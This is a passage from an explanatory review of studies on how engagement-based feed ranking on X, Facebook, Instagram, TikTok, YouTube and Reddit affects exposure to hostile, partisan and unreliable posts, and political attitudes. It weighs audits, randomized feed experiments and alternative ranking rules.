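
The table shows how the results differed with the accounts' politics. An asterisk marks figures that could easily be due to chance.

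| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |

A post counted as polarizing if it set social or political groups against each other in moral terms, for example by casting one as the other's oppressor. The increase in toxic posts came entirely from left-leaning accounts. Right-leaning posts became more common in everyone's feed, while right-leaning accounts saw fewer posts from the left.

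The overall figure for toxic posts is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 14% to 70%. All the accounts were new, the weeks after a presidential election are unusual, and a language model may not choose posts as a person would. Still, two studies with quite different designs, more than a year apart, found more hostility in the ranked feed.

### What a reply means

One possible reason for the extra hostility is that X's ranking gave heavy weight to replies, and people often reply to posts they dislike. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, a study of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Participants completed a survey about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. The researchers used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts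 from accounts the participants followed, then estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the ranked feed. They compared only posts from followed accounts, so posts from other accounts did not affect the result.

They then calculated the correlation between each person's order of values and the order in which the algorithm amplified them, where +1 means the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the exact reverse. The posts available from followed accounts matched people's values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.302. For the values that ranking amplified, the average was −0.150. The mismatch was much greater for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

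Part of that party gap may come from the values the ranking favored overall. It raised posts about tradition, security and following rules, and lowered posts about caring and concern for others. An algorithm with that tendency would suit some voters better than others even if it learned nothing from their individual behavior.

Epstein and colleagues suspect replies are also involved. People liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched their values much less closely, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). Replies were only 6.8% of reactions, but X's formula gave them far more weight than likes. A Democrat who argues with a post might therefore see more posts like it, argue with those too, and so on.

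The data on this point are thin. The 149 people gave 961 reactions, of which only about 65 (6.8%) were replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs an experimental test. The X audit by Morosini and colleagues also suggests that a person's own replies can't be the whole explanation, because its left-leaning accounts received far more toxic posts in the ranked feed even though they never wrote a reply. The algorithm might have learned from the replies of similar users, or hostile posts might have ranked well for some other reason.

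Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in a comment reported in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger. X had since boosted that prediction 15-fold for friends' posts, which Bier said had reduced ragebait to about a tenth of its earlier level. Bier was in a position to know but published no data with the comment.

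This conflicts with Li and Gao's view that replies are a sign of thought, which they base on the larger share of replies that mainstream news draws. Epstein and colleagues instead compared the posts a person replies to with the posts the same person likes. Both patterns can exist at once. Someone who writes an angry reply to an accurate newspaper report raises the reply share of mainstream news, and also leads the algorithm to show them more posts that annoy them.

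The two interpretations lead to opposite advice. A platform should give replies less weight if they mostly signal anger, but not if they mostly signal thought, because quick likes and reposts would then count for more, which helps low-credibility sources in Li and Gao's model. Reducing the weight of replies could therefore make a feed calmer but less reliable. X's boost for friends' posts might avoid the choice, since a reply to a friend is more likely to be conversation than a reply to a stranger.

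Reading the replies would help settle the matter, since Li and Gao count replies regardless of tone, and Epstein and colleagues classified the posts that people replied to, not the replies themselves. A more direct test would randomly assign some users a feed that gives less weight to replies, and record both the hostility and the reliability of what they see.

### TikTok and YouTube

TikTok's main feed consists almost entirely of recommendations, so there is no chronological version to compare it with. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) instead compared recommendations to automated accounts with different political viewing histories. Most of these accounts first watched up to 400 videos favoring one party, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. The team completed 323 runs in New York, Texas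 and Georgia over 27 weeks before the 2024 election, collecting more than 280,000 recommendations.

Accounts that had watched Republican videos received about 11.5% more material favoring their own side than accounts that had watched Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more material from the opposing side than the Republican accounts, mostly because they were shown more videos attacking their own party. They saw anti-Democratic videos at a rate of 14.2%, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican videos at 5.8%. Both groups rarely saw videos praising the other party.

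Differences in views, likes and other public measures of popularity did not explain the imbalance, but that doesn't prove TikTok favored Republicans, because the platform also uses signals that outsiders can't see. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels in the training videos belonged to officeholders, while the Republican channels belonged more often to independent creators. TikTok may have treated fans of politicians and fans of independent commentators differently. The researchers could also classify only the videos with English transcripts, which made up about a quarter of all recommendations.

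Many people feared that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step toward extremism. Some audits found politically biased recommendations when automated accounts followed them blindly. But this bias does not show that the algorithm made anyone's viewing more partisan, because the person might have chosen even more partisan videos without it.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) tested this possibility using the viewing histories of 125 real people, a sample chosen to include many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so YouTube had the same information about each account. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three each followed a simple rule: always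 play the top recommendation beside the video, pick a random one from that list, or pick a random one from the home page.

On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that copied the person. The difference was small for people who mostly watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second test, accounts switched from far-right to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the home page.

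This is the strongest support for the demand theory in any of these audits. People who watched extreme videos were choosing more extreme material than YouTube would have given them if they had let it play. But the real viewers' histories included recommendations they had clicked on, and earlier recommendations may have partly shaped their tastes. The test compares a person using recommendations with recommendations alone, so it can't show what the same person would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything. The result also applies only to the system after YouTube's major changes of 2019.

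Ranking does not favor the right on every platform. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* reports an audit with 360 automated accounts that found a leftward tilt. A platform's political slant probably depends more on its content, users and ranking formula than on ranking itself.

### Tone, party slant and reliability

Most of these results concern the tone or political leaning of posts, which don't show whether the posts are true. An angry post about a scandal, for example, can be accurate. Milli and colleagues measured emotion and hostility, Epstein and colleagues measured values, and the TikTok and YouTube audits measured political leaning. Morosini and colleagues measured both tone and leaning, but not whether posts came from low-credibility sources.

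There is less evidence on reliability, and it is mixed. Li and Gao cite a 2024 audit of X by Corsi as evidence that ranking amplifies low-credibility content. But *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), which compared news in X's two feeds, found that the ranked feed had less news but that the news was of higher quality. Both results could be right, because ranking could help the most popular posts from unreliable publishers reach more people while removing many mediocre news links from a typical user's feed.

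Li and Gao also mention research showing that misinformation sources on Facebook draw unusually high engagement per follower. Engagement measures how readers react, so this finding doesn't show how much ranking adds. The evidence from audits is therefore much less certain for the accuracy of public beliefs, which matters most in a pandemic, than for hostility.

### Why exposure is not belief

An audit can establish that a post appeared on a screen, which is only an early step in the chain from ranking to collective decisions. People may not have read the posts that an audit counts as seen. Huszár and colleagues counted a post as seen if at least half of it was visible for half a second, which is too short a time to read an argument.

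Audits that use automated accounts cannot measure changes in belief, and audits of real users usually lack the comparison group needed to attribute such changes to a feed. Every participant in the study by Milli and colleagues read posts from both feeds, mixed together, so the researchers could not have traced a later change in someone's opinions to either feed. They asked participants right after each post how they felt about their opponents, and they note that the feeling may not last.

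More slanted recommendations can also leave attitudes mostly unchanged. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, researchers built a video site that gave some people mostly recommendations from the same side as the last video they had watched, and others an even mix. The slanted recommendations had limited effects on polarization, at least over one viewing session.

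To find out whether a feed changes people's minds, researchers have to randomly assign them to different feeds and question them later. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment of this kind.

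## Experiments that switch ranking on or off

The largest experiments that randomly assigned people to different feeds took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. Meta, which owns both platforms, worked with outside academics led by Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University. Volunteers let the researchers alter their feeds for about three months, from late September to late December, and answered surveys before and after the election. (In a separate part of the project, people quit the platforms altogether.)

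The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over what they published. Michael Wagner, a professor who evaluated the collaboration for the project, judged the studies rigorous. But he also thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

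Only one of the Meta experiments switched ranking off. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a randomly chosen group a chronological feed and left the others with the usual ranked one. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

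Switching ranking off cut the time people spent on the platforms by about a fifth. University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time there than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79). Some participants spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead, so they still saw plenty of ranked content.

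Iyer reports that Facebook's chronological feed cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half, while the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Meta classed a source as untrustworthy if its fact-checking partners had caught it posting falsehoods at least twice. People also spent about 21% less time scrolling, but if the number of posts they saw fell in proportion, they still saw about a third more posts from untrustworthy sources (1.67 × 0.79 = 1.32).

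This supports the critics' view that ranking promotes hostility but contradicts their view that it promotes falsehood, at least for Facebook in late 2020. A likely reason is that Facebook's ranking did more than predict engagement. A ranked feed can push down sources that fact-checkers have flagged, whereas a chronological feed shows whatever the accounts a user follows post, and unreliable pages may post a lot.

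Guess and colleagues found that none of this had a significant effect on affective polarization, disagreement over policy, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Three months may have been too short to change them. Friends who kept their ranked feeds could also pass participants posts that ranking had made popular, as with Twitter's control group.

### Removing particular kinds of posts

The other Meta experiments kept the ranked feed but removed or demoted some of its content. They tested whether the posts critics worry about change people's attitudes, however those posts reached the feed.

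In *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. Posts go viral through resharing, which critics suspect favors inflammatory ones. The researchers advertised the study to 14.6 million users, of whom 193,880 (1.3%) consented. Without reshares, participants saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and spent about 5% less time on Facebook. Polarization did not change significantly, but participants knew less about recent news.

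*Reshares on social media amplify political news* describes the fall in news knowledge as clear among the participants but uncertain for Facebook users in general. The volunteers were not typical users, so the researchers estimated the effect on all users by giving more weight to participants from underrepresented groups. This makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted people can sway it. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat viral posts only as a source of error, since reshares carried false stories but also much of the news that people would otherwise have missed.

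Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the idea of the echo chamber by demoting everything from friends, pages and groups that appeared to share a participant's politics. Among 23,377 users, these sources' share of the feed fell from 53.7% to 36.2%, or from 143 posts to 92 on a typical day. Most of the replacements came from sources with no clear leaning, though the share from the other side also rose, from 20.7% to 27.9%.

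Participants partly compensated by commenting on and resharing the remaining like-minded posts at a higher rate, as the demand theory would predict. The researchers found no measurable effect on eight measures they had specified in advance, including affective polarization and belief in false claims, and could rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more. They also looked for effects in subgroups, such as people with strong views or little digital experience, but none of the 272 estimates was statistically significant.

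The project's newest paper, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (July 2026), addresses falsehood most directly. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues cut people's exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% and found no measurable effects on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this material.

The four experiments agree on polarization, which none of them changed measurably. The table shows the results for knowledge, beliefs and trust.

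| Change to the feed | Knowledge and beliefs | Trust and related attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | No significant change in election or news knowledge | No significant change in other key attitudes |
| No reshares | News knowledge fell among participants | No detectable change in trust in media or confidence in political institutions |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | No measurable change in belief in false claims | No measurable change in views of the electoral system |
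| Fewer posts from untrustworthy sources | No measurable change in belief in false claims or ability to spot them | No measurable change in trust in media |

A simple explanation for all these null results is that the experiments changed little of what people read about politics. Nyhan and colleagues found that political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw. At that rate, someone who sees 267 posts a day sees about 18 political ones, plus whatever political content they get from television, friends and other websites. The experiment on untrustworthy sources removed only about three posts in every 250, as the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu points out in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026).

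Exposure was uneven, however, with about 23% of Facebook users receiving nearly 80% of the posts from untrustworthy sources. For the most exposed 2.5%, such sources supplied around 60% of the political and social posts they saw from pages and groups. These users' beliefs did not change either when the posts disappeared, but UTS notes that the estimates for them are less precise. Rizoiu also stresses that "untrustworthy" meant only sources that fact-checkers had caught, so misleading posts from other sources stayed in the feed and counted as trustworthy.

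### Meta's emergency measures

The comparison group did not have Facebook's normal ranking, although the experiments relied on the assumption that it did. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes, many meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes made the ranked feed look better than it usually was, and that the chronological feed study had not reported them.

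Bagchi and colleagues used a different Meta dataset to count views of news articles across Facebook. From election day until early March 2021, the share of views going to untrustworthy publishers was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. The chronological feed study had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which is equivalent to over two-thirds more in the chronological feed. They concluded that a considerable part of that gap could be due to the emergency measures.

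As a rough calculation, if the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set at 100, the ranked feed's share is 59. If the measures lowered the ranked feed's share by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76). The measures would then explain almost half the gap, but the normal ranked feed would still contain about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one.

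That estimate of 78 could be too high, because the measures seem to have covered only a little over half of the experiment, or too low, because a surge of false election stories may have hidden part of their effect. The two studies also defined untrustworthy sources differently. Still, the measures would have had to lower the untrustworthy share by 41% throughout the experiment to eliminate the gap.

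Guess and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the original paper said a different ranking system might have produced different results, but that caveat does not disclose that the system changed during the study. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a response to two members of the project, objects that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the measures.

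People in the chronological group gave up an unusually clean ranked feed, and giving up the normal one might have improved their attitudes more. But the emergency period probably can't account for all of the null results on attitudes. When the project's first post-election survey began on November 4, participants had already spent almost six weeks with their altered feeds, and most of that time appears to have come before the measures took effect. The more serious problem in the long run is that only Meta knew what the chronological feed was being compared with. Even now, the public does not know when most of the 63 changes started or what each one did.

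### Switching ranking on at X

All of the Meta experiments took something away from people who had used a ranked feed for years. Gauthier and colleagues also tested the reverse. In 2023, X let users choose between its ranked feed, "For You", and a chronological one, "Following", so the researchers could run their experiment without the company's help by paying people to use one or the other.

They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov. At the start, 76% had the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% had the chronological one. They randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks between July and September, so about half of each group had to switch. Of the 4,965 people who finished the study, about 85% said they had stuck to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

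Among people who started with the chronological feed, switching ranking on moved an index of political views by 0.12 SD toward conservative positions, or about five percentile points for someone in the middle. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.21 SD. The index covered policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, and all three moved in that direction. Among people who started with the ranked feed, switching it off had no significant effect on any of them.

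The table shows some of the answers that make up the index, along with the accounts people followed. Random assignment allows a fair comparison between the first two columns of figures, and between the last two.

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed on ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican issues as a share of policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
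| Finds the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Does not view President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The three groups that either started with the ranked feed or received it during the study look alike, and only the people who stayed on the chronological feed differ. We would expect this pattern if ranking changes people's views fairly quickly and the change then lasts.

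Neither switch affected party identification or affective polarization. The estimates were within 0.005 SD of zero, which agrees with the Meta results. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (University of St. Gallen, 2026) suggests that opinions on current issues may shift more easily than deeper political identities, which might need much longer than seven weeks to change. In another experiment, however, moving hostile posts up or down in X's feed did change affective polarization.

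### Why switching ranking off did nothing

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to changes in which accounts people follow. The ranked feed shows users posts from accounts they don't follow, including many conservative activists, and some users start following those accounts. They still see the activists' posts after switching to the chronological feed, so turning ranking off does not undo its earlier effect.

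Several results fit this account. People who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to follow conservative activists by the end of the experiment, but not more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. The researchers also collected the posts that participants would have seen in a chronological feed. Those posts included 60% more from conservative accounts for people who had switched to the ranked feed than for people who had not. This difference did not exist before the experiment. People who switched ranking off hardly changed which accounts they followed.

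But the study never switched ranking on and then off again for the same people. It shows that ranking changes whom people follow, which makes lasting exposure to the new accounts likely, but it doesn't show that those accounts are why people's opinions persist.

Most of the initial shift probably came directly from posts in the ranked feed, not from following new accounts. The share of people who followed a conservative account was only 3.7 percentage points higher with ranking switched on. If these extra followers accounted for the whole average shift of 0.12 SD, each would have had to move by more than 3 SD (0.12 ÷ 0.037), which is implausible. The conclusion is not certain, because others may have added to the conservative accounts they already followed, and only 556 people in this group shared the necessary data.

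Alternatively, the opinions themselves may last. Someone who comes to believe that the Trump investigations are unfair may go on believing it after the posts that persuaded them have gone. This would also fit the Meta experiment on like-minded sources better. Attitudes stayed the same in that experiment although Nyhan and colleagues demoted posts even from friends and pages that participants had chosen to follow, so persistent follows can't explain the result. It is also possible that Facebook never had much effect on those attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues warn that reducing exposure to like-minded sources might lower polarization less than increasing exposure would raise it.

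Sample size is a less serious problem for the asymmetry than it may seem. The usual concern with small samples is that they miss real effects, but here the effect appeared in the smaller group, the 1,206 people who began with the chronological feed, and was absent among the 3,759 who began with the ranked one. If switching ranking off had an equal and opposite effect to switching it on, it would have moved the index by −0.12 SD. The estimate was +0.02, and its reported P value implies a confidence interval from about −0.03 to +0.06, which excludes −0.12. The effect of switching ranking on is estimated less precisely and may be too large, because it comes from comparing two groups of about 600 people each, and statistically significant results from small groups tend to overstate the true effect.

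The hardest problem is that the people who began with the chronological feed had chosen it. They were more likely to be white and to have a college degree, and they used X more for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to resemble each other on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. But reweighting can't correct for traits that nobody measured. People who turn ranking off may like to control what they see, and they might react differently to a feed that takes this control away. The asymmetry would then come from differences between the groups rather than from whether ranking was switched on or off.

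A better test would randomly assign new users to a ranked or chronological feed before they had followed anyone. A second experiment could switch ranking on for some chronological users, then switch it off again and, for half of them, remove the accounts they had followed while it was on. If views drifted back only in that half, Gauthier and colleagues would be right about the cause.

The X experiment weakens one common argument from the Meta results, that ranking must be harmless because removing it changes nothing. It does not show that ranking had a hidden effect on Facebook, because X is much more political, with about half the posts in the study's feeds classified as political, and had a different owner and ranking formula. The result also does not offer an easy remedy. Most people already have the ranked feed, and switching them back to chronological order made no measurable difference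 within seven weeks.

### Changed opinions and worse judgment

A shift toward conservative positions, like a shift to the left, does not by itself make people's beliefs less accurate. Whether a government should put immigration ahead of health care depends largely on values, so people can change their answer without believing anything false. The direction of the shift may also depend on time and place. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), sees it as a by-product of ranking for attention when the most engaging political posts happened to be conservative. In another country, the same kind of ranking might favor the left.

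To establish that ranking had damaged deliberative capacity, the experiment would have needed to show that people knew less, overlooked a serious danger, lost trust in a competent institution or became less willing to work with the other party. It measured only a rough substitute for the last of these, affective polarization, which did not change. Some of the opinions it covered depend partly on facts, but the survey could not show whether, for instance, a person thought less of Zelensky because of a false story about corruption or a true report about the war's cost.

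The change in what people saw is more concerning. News organizations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed but 11.3% in the ranked one, while political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Seeing less than half as much news could leave people less informed, as happened when Facebook users lost reshares. But the amount of news in a feed doesn't reliably predict how much people learn from it. Facebook's chronological feed contained more political content than its ranked one, and its users ended up no more knowledgeable.

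The changes in policy priorities could also matter because people who rank inflation, immigration and crime higher must rank something else lower, and a society is less likely to prepare for a risk that few voters consider urgent. The experiment does not establish that any catastrophic risk lost attention this way.

The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed, though the sample was too small to be sure of this difference. If the difference is real, switching ranking on moved the parties further apart on the issues, which may have made agreement harder even though they disliked each other no more than before.

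## Experiments that replace the ranking rule

Switching from a ranked feed to a chronological one changes many things at once, and the effects of those changes on people's feelings about the other party may cancel out. Researchers can run a more precise test by keeping the ranked feed and changing only which kinds of posts it ranks higher.

### Re-ranking without the platform's help

Browser extensions, small programs that people add to a web browser, let researchers run such tests without the company's help. When a participant opens X, the site sends the browser a batch of posts. The extension intercepts the batch before it reaches the screen and sends it to the researchers' server, where a language model or simpler classifier scores each post. The server then returns the posts in a new order, and the participant sees them on an ordinary X page.

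The method has limits. Researchers can demote any post in the batch, but they have to get any post they add from elsewhere. The extension works only in desktop browsers, although most people use social media mainly on their phones. It also changes the feeds only of people who install it.

Another method uses Bluesky, a smaller platform similar to X, where anyone can write a ranking formula and publish the result as a custom feed. Researchers can choose from the platform's public posts, not just a batch that a company has already selected, and they know the exact formula behind every feed they compare.

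### Hostile posts on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used an extension to test whether hostile political posts change how people feel about the other party. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity toward the other party, support for political violence, opposition to bipartisanship and biased judgments of political facts. Posts with at least four counted as hostile. They made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the researchers changed the feeds.

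The study ran for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign with 1,256 X users, whose feeds were unaltered for the first three days. It consisted of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it took hostile posts that matched the reader's politics from other participants' feeds and inserted them, which raised exposure by 23%.

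The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 points warmer on the feeling thermometer than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more rated it 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). The effects did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness, while those who saw more reported more of both, but the final survey showed no significant difference in emotions.

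Each interval narrowly excludes zero, so either experiment alone would be weak evidence. The two together are stronger evidence because opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The sizes of the two effects are harder to explain. If feelings changed in proportion to exposure, a 91% cut should have had about four times the effect of a 23% increase. The mismatch with that ratio could be due to chance, since both intervals are wide. The inserted posts may also have been unusually powerful because they attacked the other side from the reader's own point of view.

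The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues shows that hostile posts can affect feelings, but it doesn't show that engagement-based ranking causes people to see more of them. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than milder political posts. A formula that predicts engagement might therefore favor hostile posts mainly because they are political. When Gauthier and colleagues switched on X's entire ranking for seven weeks, affective polarization didn't change. Other posts in the ranked feed may have offset the hostile ones, or the effect that Piccardi and colleagues measured after a week may not last.

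### Five rules on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three entries with the help of expert judges, and added two algorithms of their own. They then randomly assigned each of 9,386 Americans to one of the five algorithms or to a control group that kept the platforms' normal ranking. A browser extension applied the algorithms to Facebook, X and Reddit.

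The table shows the effect of each ranker in standard deviations. A negative number means less polarization in the third column, a worse experience in the fourth and less knowledge in the fifth. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Change to the feed | Affective polarization | User experience | News knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raises posts and comments that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.041 |
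| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same and lowers insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.028 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.019 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political and social posts with ones that both parties should find valuable | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.019 |
| Add News | Adds posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.089 |

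Across all five rankers, the polarization index fell by 0.027 SD, and the gap between how warmly people felt toward the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The rankers had no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence.

Diverse Approval is the closest of the five rankers to bridging-based ranking, but it had the smallest estimated effect on polarization. The differences between rankers were too small to measure reliably, so the experiment cannot show that Diverse Approval works worse than the others. It was also an imperfect test of bridging-based ranking, because a language model guessed what average Republicans and Democrats would think of each post, and the researchers did not systematically check its guesses against real people's opinions.

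The result for news knowledge is the most discouraging for anyone hoping that better ranking would leave the public better informed. The quiz asked participants which of five recent headlines were true. Add News gave them more reliable news for at least two and a half months before the last survey, but their estimated scores fell slightly. The confidence interval excludes a gain larger than about 0.04 SD, so imprecision can't explain the disappointing result.

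A quiz with five headlines covers little of what people might have learned, however. Participants may also have known the biggest stories from television or friends already. In a different kind of experiment, described in University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, simple changes to the rules for selecting content did affect the beliefs people formed. ("SoMe" is short for social media.)

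One subgroup result is also worrying. Among participants who were neither Democrats nor Democratic-leaning, news knowledge fell by about 0.15 SD across the five rankers. Stray and colleagues tested many combinations of subgroup and outcome, so this may be a chance finding, but later studies should check it.

Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline in user experience. Respondents reported whether they had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful there, or seen something that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world. Unwelcome news or posts from strangers could easily worsen their answers. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic is more attractive in this respect because it reduced polarization by nearly as much as Add News without a significant decline in user experience.

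Some of the rankers could make it harder for a society to notice a new danger. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranker lowers posts that a classifier labels as fearmongering. The Challenging Stereotypes ranker inserts only posts that pass several filters, including filters that exclude pessimistic framing and highly specialized topics. Early warnings about an unfamiliar risk are often pessimistic and specialized. Stray and colleagues did not measure attention to such risks, so nobody knows whether these rules suppressed useful warnings.

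### Why 0.027 SD and 1.5 points differ

Of the two headline figures for polarization, the 1.5-point change comes from the feeling thermometer alone, while the index also covers how comfortable people would be with friends from each party. On the thermometer, participants rated the two parties about 40 points apart on average, with an SD of 35.07, so the 1.48-point change was 0.042 SD. The gap in comfort narrowed by 0.065 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.034 SD.

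The index fell by only 0.027, less than either of the effects it combines (0.042 and 0.034), seemingly because of how the researchers combined the answers. They standardized each answer and averaged the results, and an average of several answers usually varies less than each answer does. The published figures suggest that they did not then rescale the index to its own SD. Warmth toward the other party rose by 0.025 and warmth toward people's own party fell by 0.028, and half the sum is about 0.027. Measured in the index's own SD, the effect was probably closer to 0.04. An effect of either size would move someone in the middle of the distribution by only one or two percentiles.

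By the same numbers, about half of the improvement came from people feeling less warmly toward their own party. Weaker party loyalty might make compromise easier to accept, but it is not the same as goodwill toward opponents.

The statistical evidence for the thermometer result is also weaker. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 3 points to a very slight increase, so it was not significant at the 5% level, whereas the index result was.

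### How firm the result is

*Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with ten primary outcomes. If the rankers had changed nothing and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A simple correction for ten tests requires a P value below 0.005. The effect on user experience meets that threshold, but the effect on polarization, with a P value of about 0.02, does not.

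Stray and colleagues count time spent on the platforms as a third significant outcome. It fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit and rose by 0.32 on X. But the registered primary measure was total time across the three platforms, which fell by 0.19 minutes, a change that was not significant at the 5% level. The registered plan listed social trust only as a secondary outcome.

The polarization result is still worth taking seriously. Four of the five rankers were designed to reduce polarization, so polarization was not just one of ten unrelated outcomes. All five estimates were in the same direction, and the result agrees with what Piccardi and colleagues found on X.

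The loss of participants is a larger concern. About 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for a week and met the other requirements. The target for the final survey was up to 12,000 people, and 3,739 answered it. Just over half of the 9,386 completed at least one of the two later surveys, so the estimates of changed attitudes depend on about 5,000 people. People dropped out at similar rates with and without the new rankers, which suggests that the comparison between the groups is fair. But those who stayed may differ from other users, and 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

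Participants had used the new feeds for about three or four months when they answered the last survey in mid-January, although the experiment's official length was six months. The two Bridging rankers had started in early September 2024 and the other three in October.

The treatment affected only a small part of people's time online. The extension recorded an average of about 8.5 active minutes a day on the three sites, while about half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. Changing phone feeds too might have had a larger effect. But the effect might not grow in proportion to the time covered, because the most harmful posts may lose much of their influence after the first few, or people may respond differently on their phones.

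The effect may also depend on the platform. Among people who had not used X in the two weeks before the experiment, the index fell by only 0.015 SD, which could easily be due to chance. This group was smaller, and its result is compatible with the full effect of 0.027 SD, but it also fits the null results of the Meta experiments. A better ranking rule may matter more on a platform where politics makes up a large part of the feed.

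### What people think other people accept

A feed may also affect what people consider normal. Someone who sees insults all day might conclude that most users approve of them, or that the other party hates people like them more than it does. That could make cooperation harder even if their own feelings didn't change, because few people make concessions to opponents they expect to reject them. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* describes the concern that a feed full of outrage makes the world seem angrier and more polarized.

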